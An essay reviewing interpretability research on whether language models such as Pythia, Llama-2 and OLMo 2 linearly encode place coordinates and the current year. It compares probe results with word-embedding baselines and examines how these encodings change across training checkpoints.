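Places are a convenient test of whether a language model represents the world, because their coordinates are fixed and easy to look up. Several studies have read latitude and longitude from the hidden states of Pythia models. They all used finished models, so their results show how well Pythia represents places at the end of training, but not when it began to do so.

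### Reading coordinates off a place name

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from language models. They assembled three lists of places with known coordinates: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the contiguous United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world list contains towns, natural features such as the Caspian Sea, and buildings such as St. Peter's Basilica. It comes from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years.

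They gave the model each name, such as "Los Angeles", with no other text and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then fitted a ridge probe for latitude and longitude at each layer and averaged the two R² scores on held-out places.

The last token matters because these models process text from left to right. The hidden state at "Los" cannot contain information about "Angeles", so the last token is the first point at which the model has the whole name. However, the name itself may reveal the place's location. About a quarter of the world names had a form like "Dallas County, Iowa", where the last token is part of the state's name. Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these to forms like "Iowa's Dallas County", but "Iowa" can still influence the hidden state they probed.

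They tested six sizes of Pythia, from 160M to 6.9B, and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2. In both families, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. The scores also depended on how well known the places were. Llama-2-70B, the largest model, reached 0.91 on the world list and 0.86 on the United States, but only 0.36 on New York City, where most of the entries are obscure.

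Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same experiment on dates, using the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books, and the publication dates of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines. Llama-2-70B scored 0.84, 0.89 and 0.75 respectively. These dates are fixed facts about a person or a work, unlike the current year.

Because Pythia's scores were so much lower, Gurnee and Tegmark did their remaining tests on Llama-2 alone. In one, they tested for linearity by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 units, which can fit curved relationships. On the world list, R² for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.911 to 0.926, and on New York City it fell. A linear function therefore extracts nearly everything that the small network could.

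They also varied the text before the name. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but ten random tokens lowered the score considerably. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, however, found large gains for French towns when the prompt asked where the town was. They probed the last layer, used other models and had to separate places within a single country, any of which might explain the difference. Researchers who compare checkpoints should therefore use the same prompt throughout, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second prompt.

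### A map or a list of countries

A linear probe can reach a high R² even if the model does not represent where places are. Suppose a model has one feature for each country, which equals 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise, and has no information about where the countries are. A probe can set each feature's weight to the average latitude of the training places in that country. It will then predict a latitude in the middle of the right country every time, but the geography will have come from the probe's training data.

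Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that such a predictor, given only each place's true country, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on the same list of places. This is better than Llama-2-70B.

Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated this problem. They refitted the probe with all the places in one country left out, tested it on that country, and repeated this for each country. They measured proximity error, which for Lyon is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to Lyon's true position than Lyon's own predicted position. Guessing gives 0.5. The average for Llama-2-70B was 0.071 when the probe's training data included the country and 0.164 when it did not. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the average training location, but at the wrong distance.

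This is evidence that the model itself represents some geography, but Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak. A model with features for larger regions, such as "in Western Europe" or "in the tropics", could produce the same result. In a similar test, they left out a whole type of place, such as natural features, and the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The probe's directions are therefore largely shared between types of place, such as cities and lakes.

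Barenholtz instead left whole continents out of the probe's training data, and included Pythia-2.8B. The probe did worse than guessing the mean, with an R² of −0.31 for latitude and −0.74 for longitude. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 142 degrees. Llama-2-7B also scored below zero. A model could have a good map and still fail this test, because if its hidden states arrange places on a curved surface, a linear function fitted on four continents will mispredict locations on the fifth.

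### Pythia from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Gurnee and Tegmark published their Pythia scores only as curves. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) report numerical scores in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They took 39,504 places from the same world list and put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" They again probed the last token of the name, so of the question's other words, only "Where is" could affect the result. They held out a fifth of the places for testing and used each model's best layer, which was usually the last. Their smallest model, Pythia-14M, is smaller than any of the original eight Pythia models.

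The table puts their Pythia scores beside Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for Llama-2.

| Model | Training tokens | R² on world places |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 300 billion | 0.34 |
| Pythia-160M | 300 billion | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1B | 300 billion | 0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 trillion | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2 trillion | 0.91 |

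The score for Pythia-2.8B seems reliable, since Barenholtz got 0.74 using bare names and a different way of choosing the layer. Factors other than size also affect the score. Godey and colleagues found that BERT-Large, an older model that can use the text on both sides of a word, did as well as Pythia-1B despite having a third as many parameters.

Some of the improvement with size could come from the probe, because larger models have longer hidden states, which give the regression more numbers to work with. Godey and colleagues tested this by doubling the length of each hidden state with a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy gives the regression no new information, whereas the extra numbers in a larger model are not copies.

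In Barenholtz's data, reducing Pythia-2.8B's hidden states to their 300 principal components (the directions in which they vary most) lowered R² only from 0.76 to 0.74 for latitude and from 0.79 to 0.78 for longitude. Pythia-160M scored 0.55 with 768 numbers per hidden state. The larger model therefore scores higher even when its probe uses fewer numbers.

Godey and colleagues also examined why models locate some places better than others. They counted 15 million mentions of country names in a 3.5-million-document extract of the Pile. Places in frequently mentioned countries tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. A place's own population did not correlate with the error. Southern places had larger errors than northern ones at every model size.

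The mention counts are by country because many place names are ambiguous. Fully is a town in Switzerland, for example, but the word "fully" rarely refers to it. Every place in France has the same count, so the correlation cannot show whether Pythia locates an obscure French village less accurately than Lyon. It also cannot show whether a model learns frequently mentioned places sooner, because testing that requires comparing training checkpoints.

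The average error fell on every continent as models grew, but the errors became more unequal. Godey and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is proportional to the average difference between two countries' errors divided by the average error. For example, if two countries have errors of 10 and 20 in a small model and 4 and 12 in a large one, the difference shrinks from 10 to 8, but the average falls proportionally more, from 15 to 8, so the coefficient rises. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased, which is true in relative terms, even though the average error did not increase on any continent.

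### Why a size curve is not a training curve

The rise from 0.34 to 0.75 is a size curve, because it compares Pythia models that differ only in their number of parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens. A training curve would follow one model as it trains on more text. In Decoupes and Guille's size curve, which covers models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models tended to locate French towns more accurately.

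The same size curve could result from very different training histories. Pythia-2.8B might have reached its final R² of 0.75 after 10 billion tokens and stayed there, or it might have improved steadily until the end of training.

A small finished model is also a poor substitute for an early checkpoint of a large one. Pythia-160M has trained on all 300 billion tokens but may lack the capacity to store the locations of thousands of towns, whereas an early checkpoint of Pythia-2.8B has the capacity but has trained on less text. If both scored 0.55, the small model might place most towns in roughly the right region, while the early checkpoint might place famous towns accurately and have no information about the rest.

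*EvoLM* (2025) compared models that completed training on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general and mathematical tasks. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not had that final phase. A coordinate probe on Pythia at 40 billion tokens may therefore underestimate what a model of that size can learn from 40 billion tokens.

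Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the gap between Pythia and Llama-2 comes mainly from the amount of training text, since Llama-2 trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. If so, R² should continue to rise well past the point where Pythia's training ends. Comparing the two families can't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because they also differ in their text, tokenizers and architecture. The checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B could show whether R² keeps rising, because the model's first training stage runs to 3.9 trillion tokens.

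Gurnee and Tegmark suggested in 2023 that comparing checkpoints could show whether a model organises its country and region features into a map gradually or at a particular point. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a study of Pythia or OLMo. The closest studies measured other things. He et al. found that Pythia-160M's output embeddings had begun to group place words together by step 1,000. Liu et al. dated the point at which models could name capitals, which requires a country's name but not its position. The 2025 study *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* found three phases in how the hidden states of Pythia and OLMo 2 spread out over their available directions, but this spread does not show whether the states encode where cities are.

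A study of coordinates would also need a step-0 baseline, which neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Godey and colleagues reported. Name endings such as "shire" or "stan" narrow down the region, so a probe can partly recover location even before training. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe recovered the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections with an R² of 0.988 from a trained network and about 0.53 from a random network of the same design. Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, gave an artificial example by probing an untrained network for coordinates after including a noisy version of them in its input.

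The choice of coordinates matters too. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific, but they are on opposite sides of the 180-degree line, so their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees. A probe that put them close together would get a very large error. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoided this by predicting each place's position on a globe. For latitude φ and longitude θ, the position is

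(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos θ, cos φ sin θ, sin φ).

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another Meta model, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This average covers only the easier places, since jacob_drori had removed about 7,000 that the model put in the wrong country when asked.

### How far word associations go

A commenter on that post, gabrielrecc, suspected that much simpler models would produce a similar globe because nearby places occur in text with similar words. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had already reported some evidence for this in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, where language models that use context were not significantly better at geography than Word2Vec, which learns static word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark considered that result limited because the largest model tested had only 345 million parameters.

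Barenholtz repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places, which makes the objection much harder to dismiss. The argument has four premises:

1. Static embeddings record which words occur near each other and do no further computation on a name.
2. They predict coordinates on the same places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59.
3. Static vectors for particular places, as opposed to the words in their names, do as well as Pythia-2.8B.
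4. The language models' advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country. Within countries, every representation orders places poorly.

Barenholtz concludes that a high probe score cannot by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words.

To test the second premise, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same type of probe. He used three common sets of static embeddings. GloVe scored 0.50 on places and 0.50 on the death years of historical figures, Word2Vec scored 0.56 and 0.42, and fastText scored 0.59 and 0.57. Each word has a single vector of 300 numbers, so Paris in Texas can be distinguished from Paris in France only by including the word "Texas" in the average.

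They succeed because text about a region has a characteristic vocabulary. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of places further east, and found British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Words typical of western places included the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". "Dengue", a tropical disease, was typical of southern ones. Together these words indicate roughly where a place is, although none of them gives a coordinate.

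For the third premise, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which also gives each Wikipedia article a static vector. It learns an article's vector from the words around links to that article and from the articles connected to it by links, so the two Parises have separate vectors. The table covers only the places and people that have an article vector. Every score is slightly higher than it would be on the full lists, because these items are easier.

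| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
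| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The correlations in the fourth column bear on the last premise. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the differences. A probe that identified only the country would score 0, and one that ordered each country's places perfectly would score 1. The probe on Pythia-2.8B scored 0.21 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude, so it is only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two towns in the same country is further north.

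The pattern for years of death is similar. Nearly all the variation in the list is between centuries, and no representation gave a meaningful ordering of people within a century. The article vectors did better than Pythia-2.8B and about as well as Llama-2-7B.

This comparison tests whether something simpler than the network already contains the map, as the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues requires. For Pythia-2.8B, something simpler contains most of it. An R² of 0.75 is not enough to show that the model has a map of the world in any stronger sense than a table of word associations does.

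### What the word-vector baseline leaves unexplained

Pythia-2.8B and the article vectors have similar R², but Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, about half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong side of the world can cancel out a large improvement on ordinary ones. Pythia seems to locate a typical place much more accurately but make more very large errors. Barenholtz points out the difference in median error for Llama-2 but not for Pythia.

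The comparison also favors the article vectors. Each one belongs to a known place, while Pythia has to infer which place a name refers to. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the article vectors as proof that word associations can be enough, not as a fair comparison with Pythia.

Before Pythia's first layer, the vector for the last token of a place name gives an R² of 0.50 for latitude and 0.57 for longitude, about the same as static embeddings. By layer 24, the scores rise to 0.76 and 0.79. Names usually span several tokens, but averaging the starting vectors of all of them gives only 0.52 and 0.60, so most of the gain comes from computation in the layers.

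Another of Barenholtz's experiments weakens the claim about order within countries. It removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to almost zero, as expected when countries account for nearly all the variation. But in Pythia-2.8B the correlation within countries rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude. An ordinary probe mainly fits the differences between countries, because they account for most of the error, and largely misses finer detail, so Pythia's hidden states contain more local geography than such a probe reveals.

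Some of that detail is also in static embeddings. When Barenholtz removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.34. The remaining correlations could still come from richer word associations than GloVe captures. Without the same test on the article vectors alone, it is unclear how much of this local order is specific to the language model.

Llama-2-7B has a clearer advantage over the article vectors. Its R² is about 0.11 higher, its median error is less than a third of theirs, and it orders places within countries better. The objection is therefore stronger against Pythia than against larger models that trained on more text. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7B.

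As Barenholtz acknowledges, static embeddings also cannot explain evidence from interventions, because a baseline for probes does not test what a model uses. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They held one "time neuron" at a series of values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". For all three works they tried, changing this neuron could change the decade the model predicted.

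They also set "space neurons" to zero and looked for where the model's predictions on Wikipedia text got worse. For one neuron, the predictions that worsened most included the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another, they were mostly about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. These neurons evidently help the model predict text about places.

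But the evidence is thin. Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, and they worked with Llama-2-7B, not Pythia. A model with only region features could also get worse at predicting "Europe" when a neuron is removed. A stronger experiment would shift a city's hidden state north along the latitude direction and check whether the model's answers about the city's climate, neighbours and distances changed to match.

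### How word co-occurrence can produce a map

Barenholtz shows that static embeddings contain geographic information, but not why a linear probe can read it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive this linearly readable form from how often words occur near each other (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j close together in text, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. The quantity

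M_ij ≈ log (P_ij / (P_i P_j))

is positive when two words occur together more often than chance and negative when they do so less often. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately choose the word vectors w so that w_i · w_j is close to M_ij. The geometry of the vectors therefore depends on the pattern of numbers in M.

Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words with a position in space or time, M_ij depends only on how far apart i and j are:

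M_ij = C(distance between i and j).

"March" and "April" occur together more often than chance would predict, and "August" and "September" do so by about the same margin. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same number of months leaves that margin about the same.

For the twelve months, M is then a 12 × 12 table in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. The slowest wave goes around once per year and, since nearby months have the strongest associations, it has the largest eigenvalue apart from a constant pattern. It comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, so the two main coordinates of month i are proportional to

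(cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)).

The months form twelve points evenly spaced around a circle, in calendar order. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places vary in two dimensions, and the main patterns are slow waves across the map, such as one that rises from one coast to the other. A weighted sum of a few waves can approximate a steady increase from west to east, which is what a linear probe for longitude needs. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best such probe shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of wave patterns it can use and D is the number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes twice as many patterns for years and four times as many for places.

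Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on static embeddings they made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained language model from Google. The months formed a circle in both. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns in both resembled those from a simplified model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance. The comparison for states is visual, and they had to leave out one pattern in Gemma that separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

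The geometry also persists when the most direct evidence for it is removed from the data. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrences between months to chance level, so that the data no longer directly linked "March" to "April". The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal ("ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August") and carry the same information indirectly. The same should apply to geography, and Barenholtz has some evidence that it does: removing the directions associated with country names from GloVe vectors lowered R² for latitude only from 0.47 to about 0.37.

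*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. It found ordered circles in simple autoencoders trained on word counts from two bodies of text. But a circle in the hidden states does not mean a model treats the calendar as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined hidden states for weekdays in excerpts of web text and found that they did not systematically fill the gaps between consecutive days. A map of US states could likewise be 48 separate points, with no information about the land between them.

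### Early or late formation

If co-occurrence produces the map, a rough version should form early in training. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned which pairs of words go together before they learned more complex patterns. Pythia also processes enough text early on. It reaches 2.7 billion tokens by about step 1,300, less than 1% of the way through training, although the Pile has a smaller share of facts about places than Wikipedia.

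The mathematics also suggests the order in which a model learns to separate places. Karkada and colleagues approximate Word2Vec as gradient descent on ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where W is the matrix of word vectors. While the vectors are still small, the part of W along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ grows roughly as e^(4λt), where t is training time. Patterns with larger eigenvalues grow faster, and for places the broadest patterns have the largest eigenvalues. By this reasoning, a model should separate continents before countries and countries before towns. A transformer is much more complicated than Word2Vec, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

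Barenholtz did not discuss training, but the word-association view suggests that R² would rise in two stages. It would first rise quickly to about 0.5 or 0.6, the range that static embeddings reach. It would then rise more slowly as the model learned to combine the tokens of a name and connect them with a particular place, which should take longest for places that the training text rarely mentions. A fixed onset threshold of 0.5 would show only when the first stage occurred.

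If Gurnee and Tegmark's idea of a later reorganisation is right, the model would instead learn which country or region each place belongs to first, and only afterwards arrange those features into a coherent map, either suddenly or gradually. R² might barely change during this rearrangement, because country membership alone gives an R² of 0.96.

An early rise in R² would therefore fit both views. The proximity error for countries left out of the probe's training data and the order of places within a country after country information is removed are more informative. If these two measures improved long after R² had levelled off, and static embeddings could not explain the improvement, that would support the view that the map forms late.

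## What year it is: the present date across OLMo 2's training stages

A model can contain accurate dates for past events, such as the years of death in the previous section, without representing what year it is now. Documents from 1995 and 2020 agree that Mozart died in 1791, but 2010 is in the future for the first and in the past for the second.

A prompt can also supply the year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer changes from Real Madrid to Juventus if the year is 2020. In four finished models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the stated year changed the hidden state at the person's name, and most of that change was specific to the person. A general shift for the year, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of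 the effect. These models can select the right fact for a stated year, but we can't infer from this what they do when the prompt gives no year.

The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't explain a notion of the present either. It assumes that the association between two years depends only on how far apart they are, so it doesn't distinguish the current year, which differs from the others because verbs change tense around it. A model could arrange all the years in order along a curve without marking any of them as the present.

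### Two measures of the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the present in two ways. Their associative current year comes from verb tense. They gave a model the prompt "In y there" for every year y from 1950 to 2050. For each year they added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next token, and did the same for "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the second total is larger:

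min { y : p_y(past) < p_y(present or future) }.

Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2021 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 2022 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2023 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

If past-tense forms also score higher than present-tense forms in every earlier year, this model's associative current year is 2023. A shift of 0.03 from the past to the present forms in the 2022 row would change the associative current year to 2022. A one-year difference between two checkpoints can therefore reflect a very small change in the model.

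The measure should usually give a year near the end of the training text, but not necessarily the last one. Suppose writers always use the past tense for years that are over and the present or future tense for the rest. Then p_y(past) is roughly the share of sentences about year y that people wrote after y ended. The share is nearly 100% for 1990 and zero for the last year in the training text. The associative year is the first year for which this share is below half. If people mostly write about a year while it is happening, the associative year could fall a year or two before the text ends.

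The declarative current year is the year a model gives when prompted for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", took the model's most probable answer to each, and averaged the years. For models with chat training, they used questions instead. Some of the prompts for base models (those without chat training) are poor tests of the model's current year. One is "Write a story. Story: The year is", but a story can be set in any year.

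### The two years at OLMo 2's checkpoints

OLMo 2's pretraining text ends in December 2023. In the 1B model's checkpoints, the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout stage 1, then was 2023 or 2024 from stage 2 through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The declarative year matched the text's final year, 2023, only after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers.

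| | Associative, 1B | Associative, 7B | Declarative, 1B | Declarative, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2021 | 2022 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 2016 ± 3.7 |
| Stage 2 | 2023 | 2024 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 2016 ± 3.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | little change | little change | 2023 ± 0.0 | 2023 ± 0.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the prompts that produced a year. All ten prompts did so, except with the 7B model in stage 1, where nine did. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the year they produced an average probability of 4% to 6%. Afterwards the average was 60% for the 1B model and 53% for the 7B, and every prompt produced the same year.

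The result for the 7B model is less clear than the table suggests. In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues describe its associative year as stable throughout pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 2022 and 2024. The 1B model is better evidence for a jump, partly because its final weights come from a single stage-2 run.

To find out what fine-tuning contributes to the declarative year, they fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered data. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model answered nine of the ten prompts with a year, always 2021, and gave it an average probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned on the unaltered data, answered 2023 with a probability of 48%.

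van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that models acquire the declarative year only in post-training. The experiment without years suggests something weaker. That model must have got 2021 almost entirely from pretraining, since its fine-tuning data contained no years. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model answer the question consistently, and the years in the normal data then moved the answer from 2021 to 2023.

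In eight other versions, they shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The declarative year followed to within a year each time, so a shift of 200 years produced a model that gave the year as 2223. The associative year responded unevenly:

| Shift in the fine-tuning data | Target year | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
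| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

van Adrichem and colleagues count this as a failure to move the associative year, because it matched the target only once. But three of the four forward shifts moved it by years or decades, and none of the backward shifts took it below 2020. One possible reason is that pretraining includes a great many sentences that put 1990 in the past and very few about 2040, so fine-tuning has less to overcome when it moves the boundary forward.

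### Whether the two years are one representation

The two measures don't seem to depend on a single representation of the present, because changing one mostly leaves the other unchanged. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited the 1B model's weights to alter its associations between years and tenses, the associative year moved to within six years of each of the eight targets, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the declarative year left the associative year between 2020 and 2023.

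The declarative and associative years also respond differently to a date stated in the prompt. One version of the 1B model was fine-tuned with a statement of the current year before each example, and the stated year was then changed. The declarative year matched the new year exactly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the associative year did so for only 1.7%.

The associative year also does not extend to other questions about the present. On 54 prompts such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", the base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 in 4% of cases and a real but older answer in 81%. At the end of pretraining, the models have something closer to what Li and colleagues call a local world model, which holds for some inputs and not others, than to a general record of the date.

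### What the text of each stage implies

van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the associative year comes from the text by computing it from the training data directly. They took the text from 10,000 training steps of stage 1 and 5,500 steps of stage 2 and built two simple counting models. The n-gram model counts how often each of the five verbs follows the exact words "In [year] there". The co-occurrence model counts how often the verbs appear anywhere in the same sentence as "in [year]".

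| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The year in all four rows becomes later at the stage boundary. In stage 1, the co-occurrence counts match the models only approximately, giving a year four or five years earlier.

Comparing the whole pattern of tenses from 1950 to 2050 is a fuller test than comparing only the year where the tense changes. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this using cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of probabilities are closer. The cross-entropy between the language models and the n-gram counts was 0.34 to 0.36. The counts beat a baseline that used the overall frequency of each tense, ignoring the year, by 0.28 to 0.40 in stage 1 and by 0.12 to 0.19 in stage 2. The counts therefore help predict how the models use tense, though their advantage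 over the baseline is smaller in stage 2, where the year jumps.

The only Pythia results are for finished models. The table compares the associative year with an older method from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which dates a model by finding the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles the model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied that method to OLMo 2 themselves.

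| Finished model | Training text ends | Associative year | Best-predicted Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, deduplicated | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia-1.4B, deduplicated | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia-6.9B, deduplicated | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | 2022 | early 2020 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
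| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

The Wikipedia method works well for Pythia because the Pile contains one Wikipedia snapshot, from March 2020. For OLMo 2, the method's estimate is off by five years. As Cheng and colleagues showed for earlier models, web crawls contain many old copies of pages, which shift the estimate earlier.

Over 13 base models, the associative year was off by an average of 0.85 years and the Wikipedia method by 2.71. This is a weaker test of the associative year than it appears, because the training text of all 13 models ends in either 2020 or 2023, and the five that end in 2020 all trained on the Pile. The measure can also be unstable. When the prompt included a month as well as a year, OLMo 2 7B's tense changed at January 2029, five years later than with the simpler prompt.

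### A direction for the year in OLMo 2 7B

van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the tense. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains an intervention instead of a probe. It starts with a base prompt such as "In 1920, there" and a source prompt such as "In 2150, there". If h_b and h_s are the two hidden states at the same layer and token, the intervention replaces h_b with

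h_b + ((h_s − h_b) · v) v,

where v is a direction of length 1. This gives the base run the source run's value along v and leaves everything else in the hidden state unchanged. If v carries the information that determines tense, the model should now continue "In 1920, there" with "will" or "is". The method adjusts v to make this happen as often as possible on 20,480 training pairs, then tests it on 1,024 new ones.

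A single direction was enough at layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. (OLMo 2 splits a year into two tokens, such as "200" and "2".)

Editing a random direction produced the expected tense in 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which both prompts required the same tense. The search scored 0% on a version of the model with random weights, but this control is less informative because an untrained network probably would not predict any of the five verbs, whichever direction one edits.

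Two other controls tested whether the direction is specific to years. When the source was an arithmetic problem with a number that looks like a year, such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", the swap worked in more than 90% of cases at five early layers but in only 35% by layer 20. The early layers therefore seem to represent the size of the number, whether or not it is a date. When the source was a phrase such as "In summary there", the swap mostly failed, but it changed the tense in up to 46% of cases at some middle layers, so the direction may partly represent tense in general at those layers.

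The direction represents the year in the prompt, or whether that year is past or future, but does not by itself represent the current year, which is the point on this scale where the model changes tense. The prompts ranged from the year 1000 to 4000, so only a few pairs can have included years around 2023, where the tense changes.

van Adrichem and colleagues ran this search only on OLMo 2 7B and report no series of checkpoints for it. It is therefore unknown when the direction forms, or whether the jump at the stage boundary changes the direction itself or only the point on it where the tense changes.

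### When Pythia can put years in order

There is checkpoint evidence for a related ability, choosing a year later than another. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave Pythia models 200 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They scored each model by

Σ p(y) for y from 33 to 99, minus Σ p(y) for y from 00 to 32,

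so a model that always chooses a valid year scores 1 and one that never does scores −1.

The study used all 154 checkpoints. Models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task at about the same rate. The ability appeared just after the models developed induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), developed around the same time.

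This is early, at less than 1% of Pythia's training, but the task requires no knowledge of history, because the war in the prompt has no name and a model can succeed by choosing a larger number. Putting real events in order is harder. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked finished models which of two events came first. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 scored about 50%, or chance, although the models tested could often give the year of an event. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of event order at Pythia or OLMo checkpoints.

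### New text or more training

The jump in OLMo 2's associative year is one of the few cases where we can compare the effect of new text with the effect of more training. The 1B model trained on 4 trillion tokens in stage 1, and its associative year stayed within the same three-year range. If longer training were enough to move the year forward, the year should have drifted during stage 1. It moved when the text changed, and in the same direction as the counts, which involve no training.

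New text is therefore the best explanation, although the learning-rate schedule also changes at the boundary. Pythia could help test this explanation because its mix of text stays the same throughout training. If the associative year at Pythia's checkpoints also jumped late in training, a change in the text could not explain that jump.

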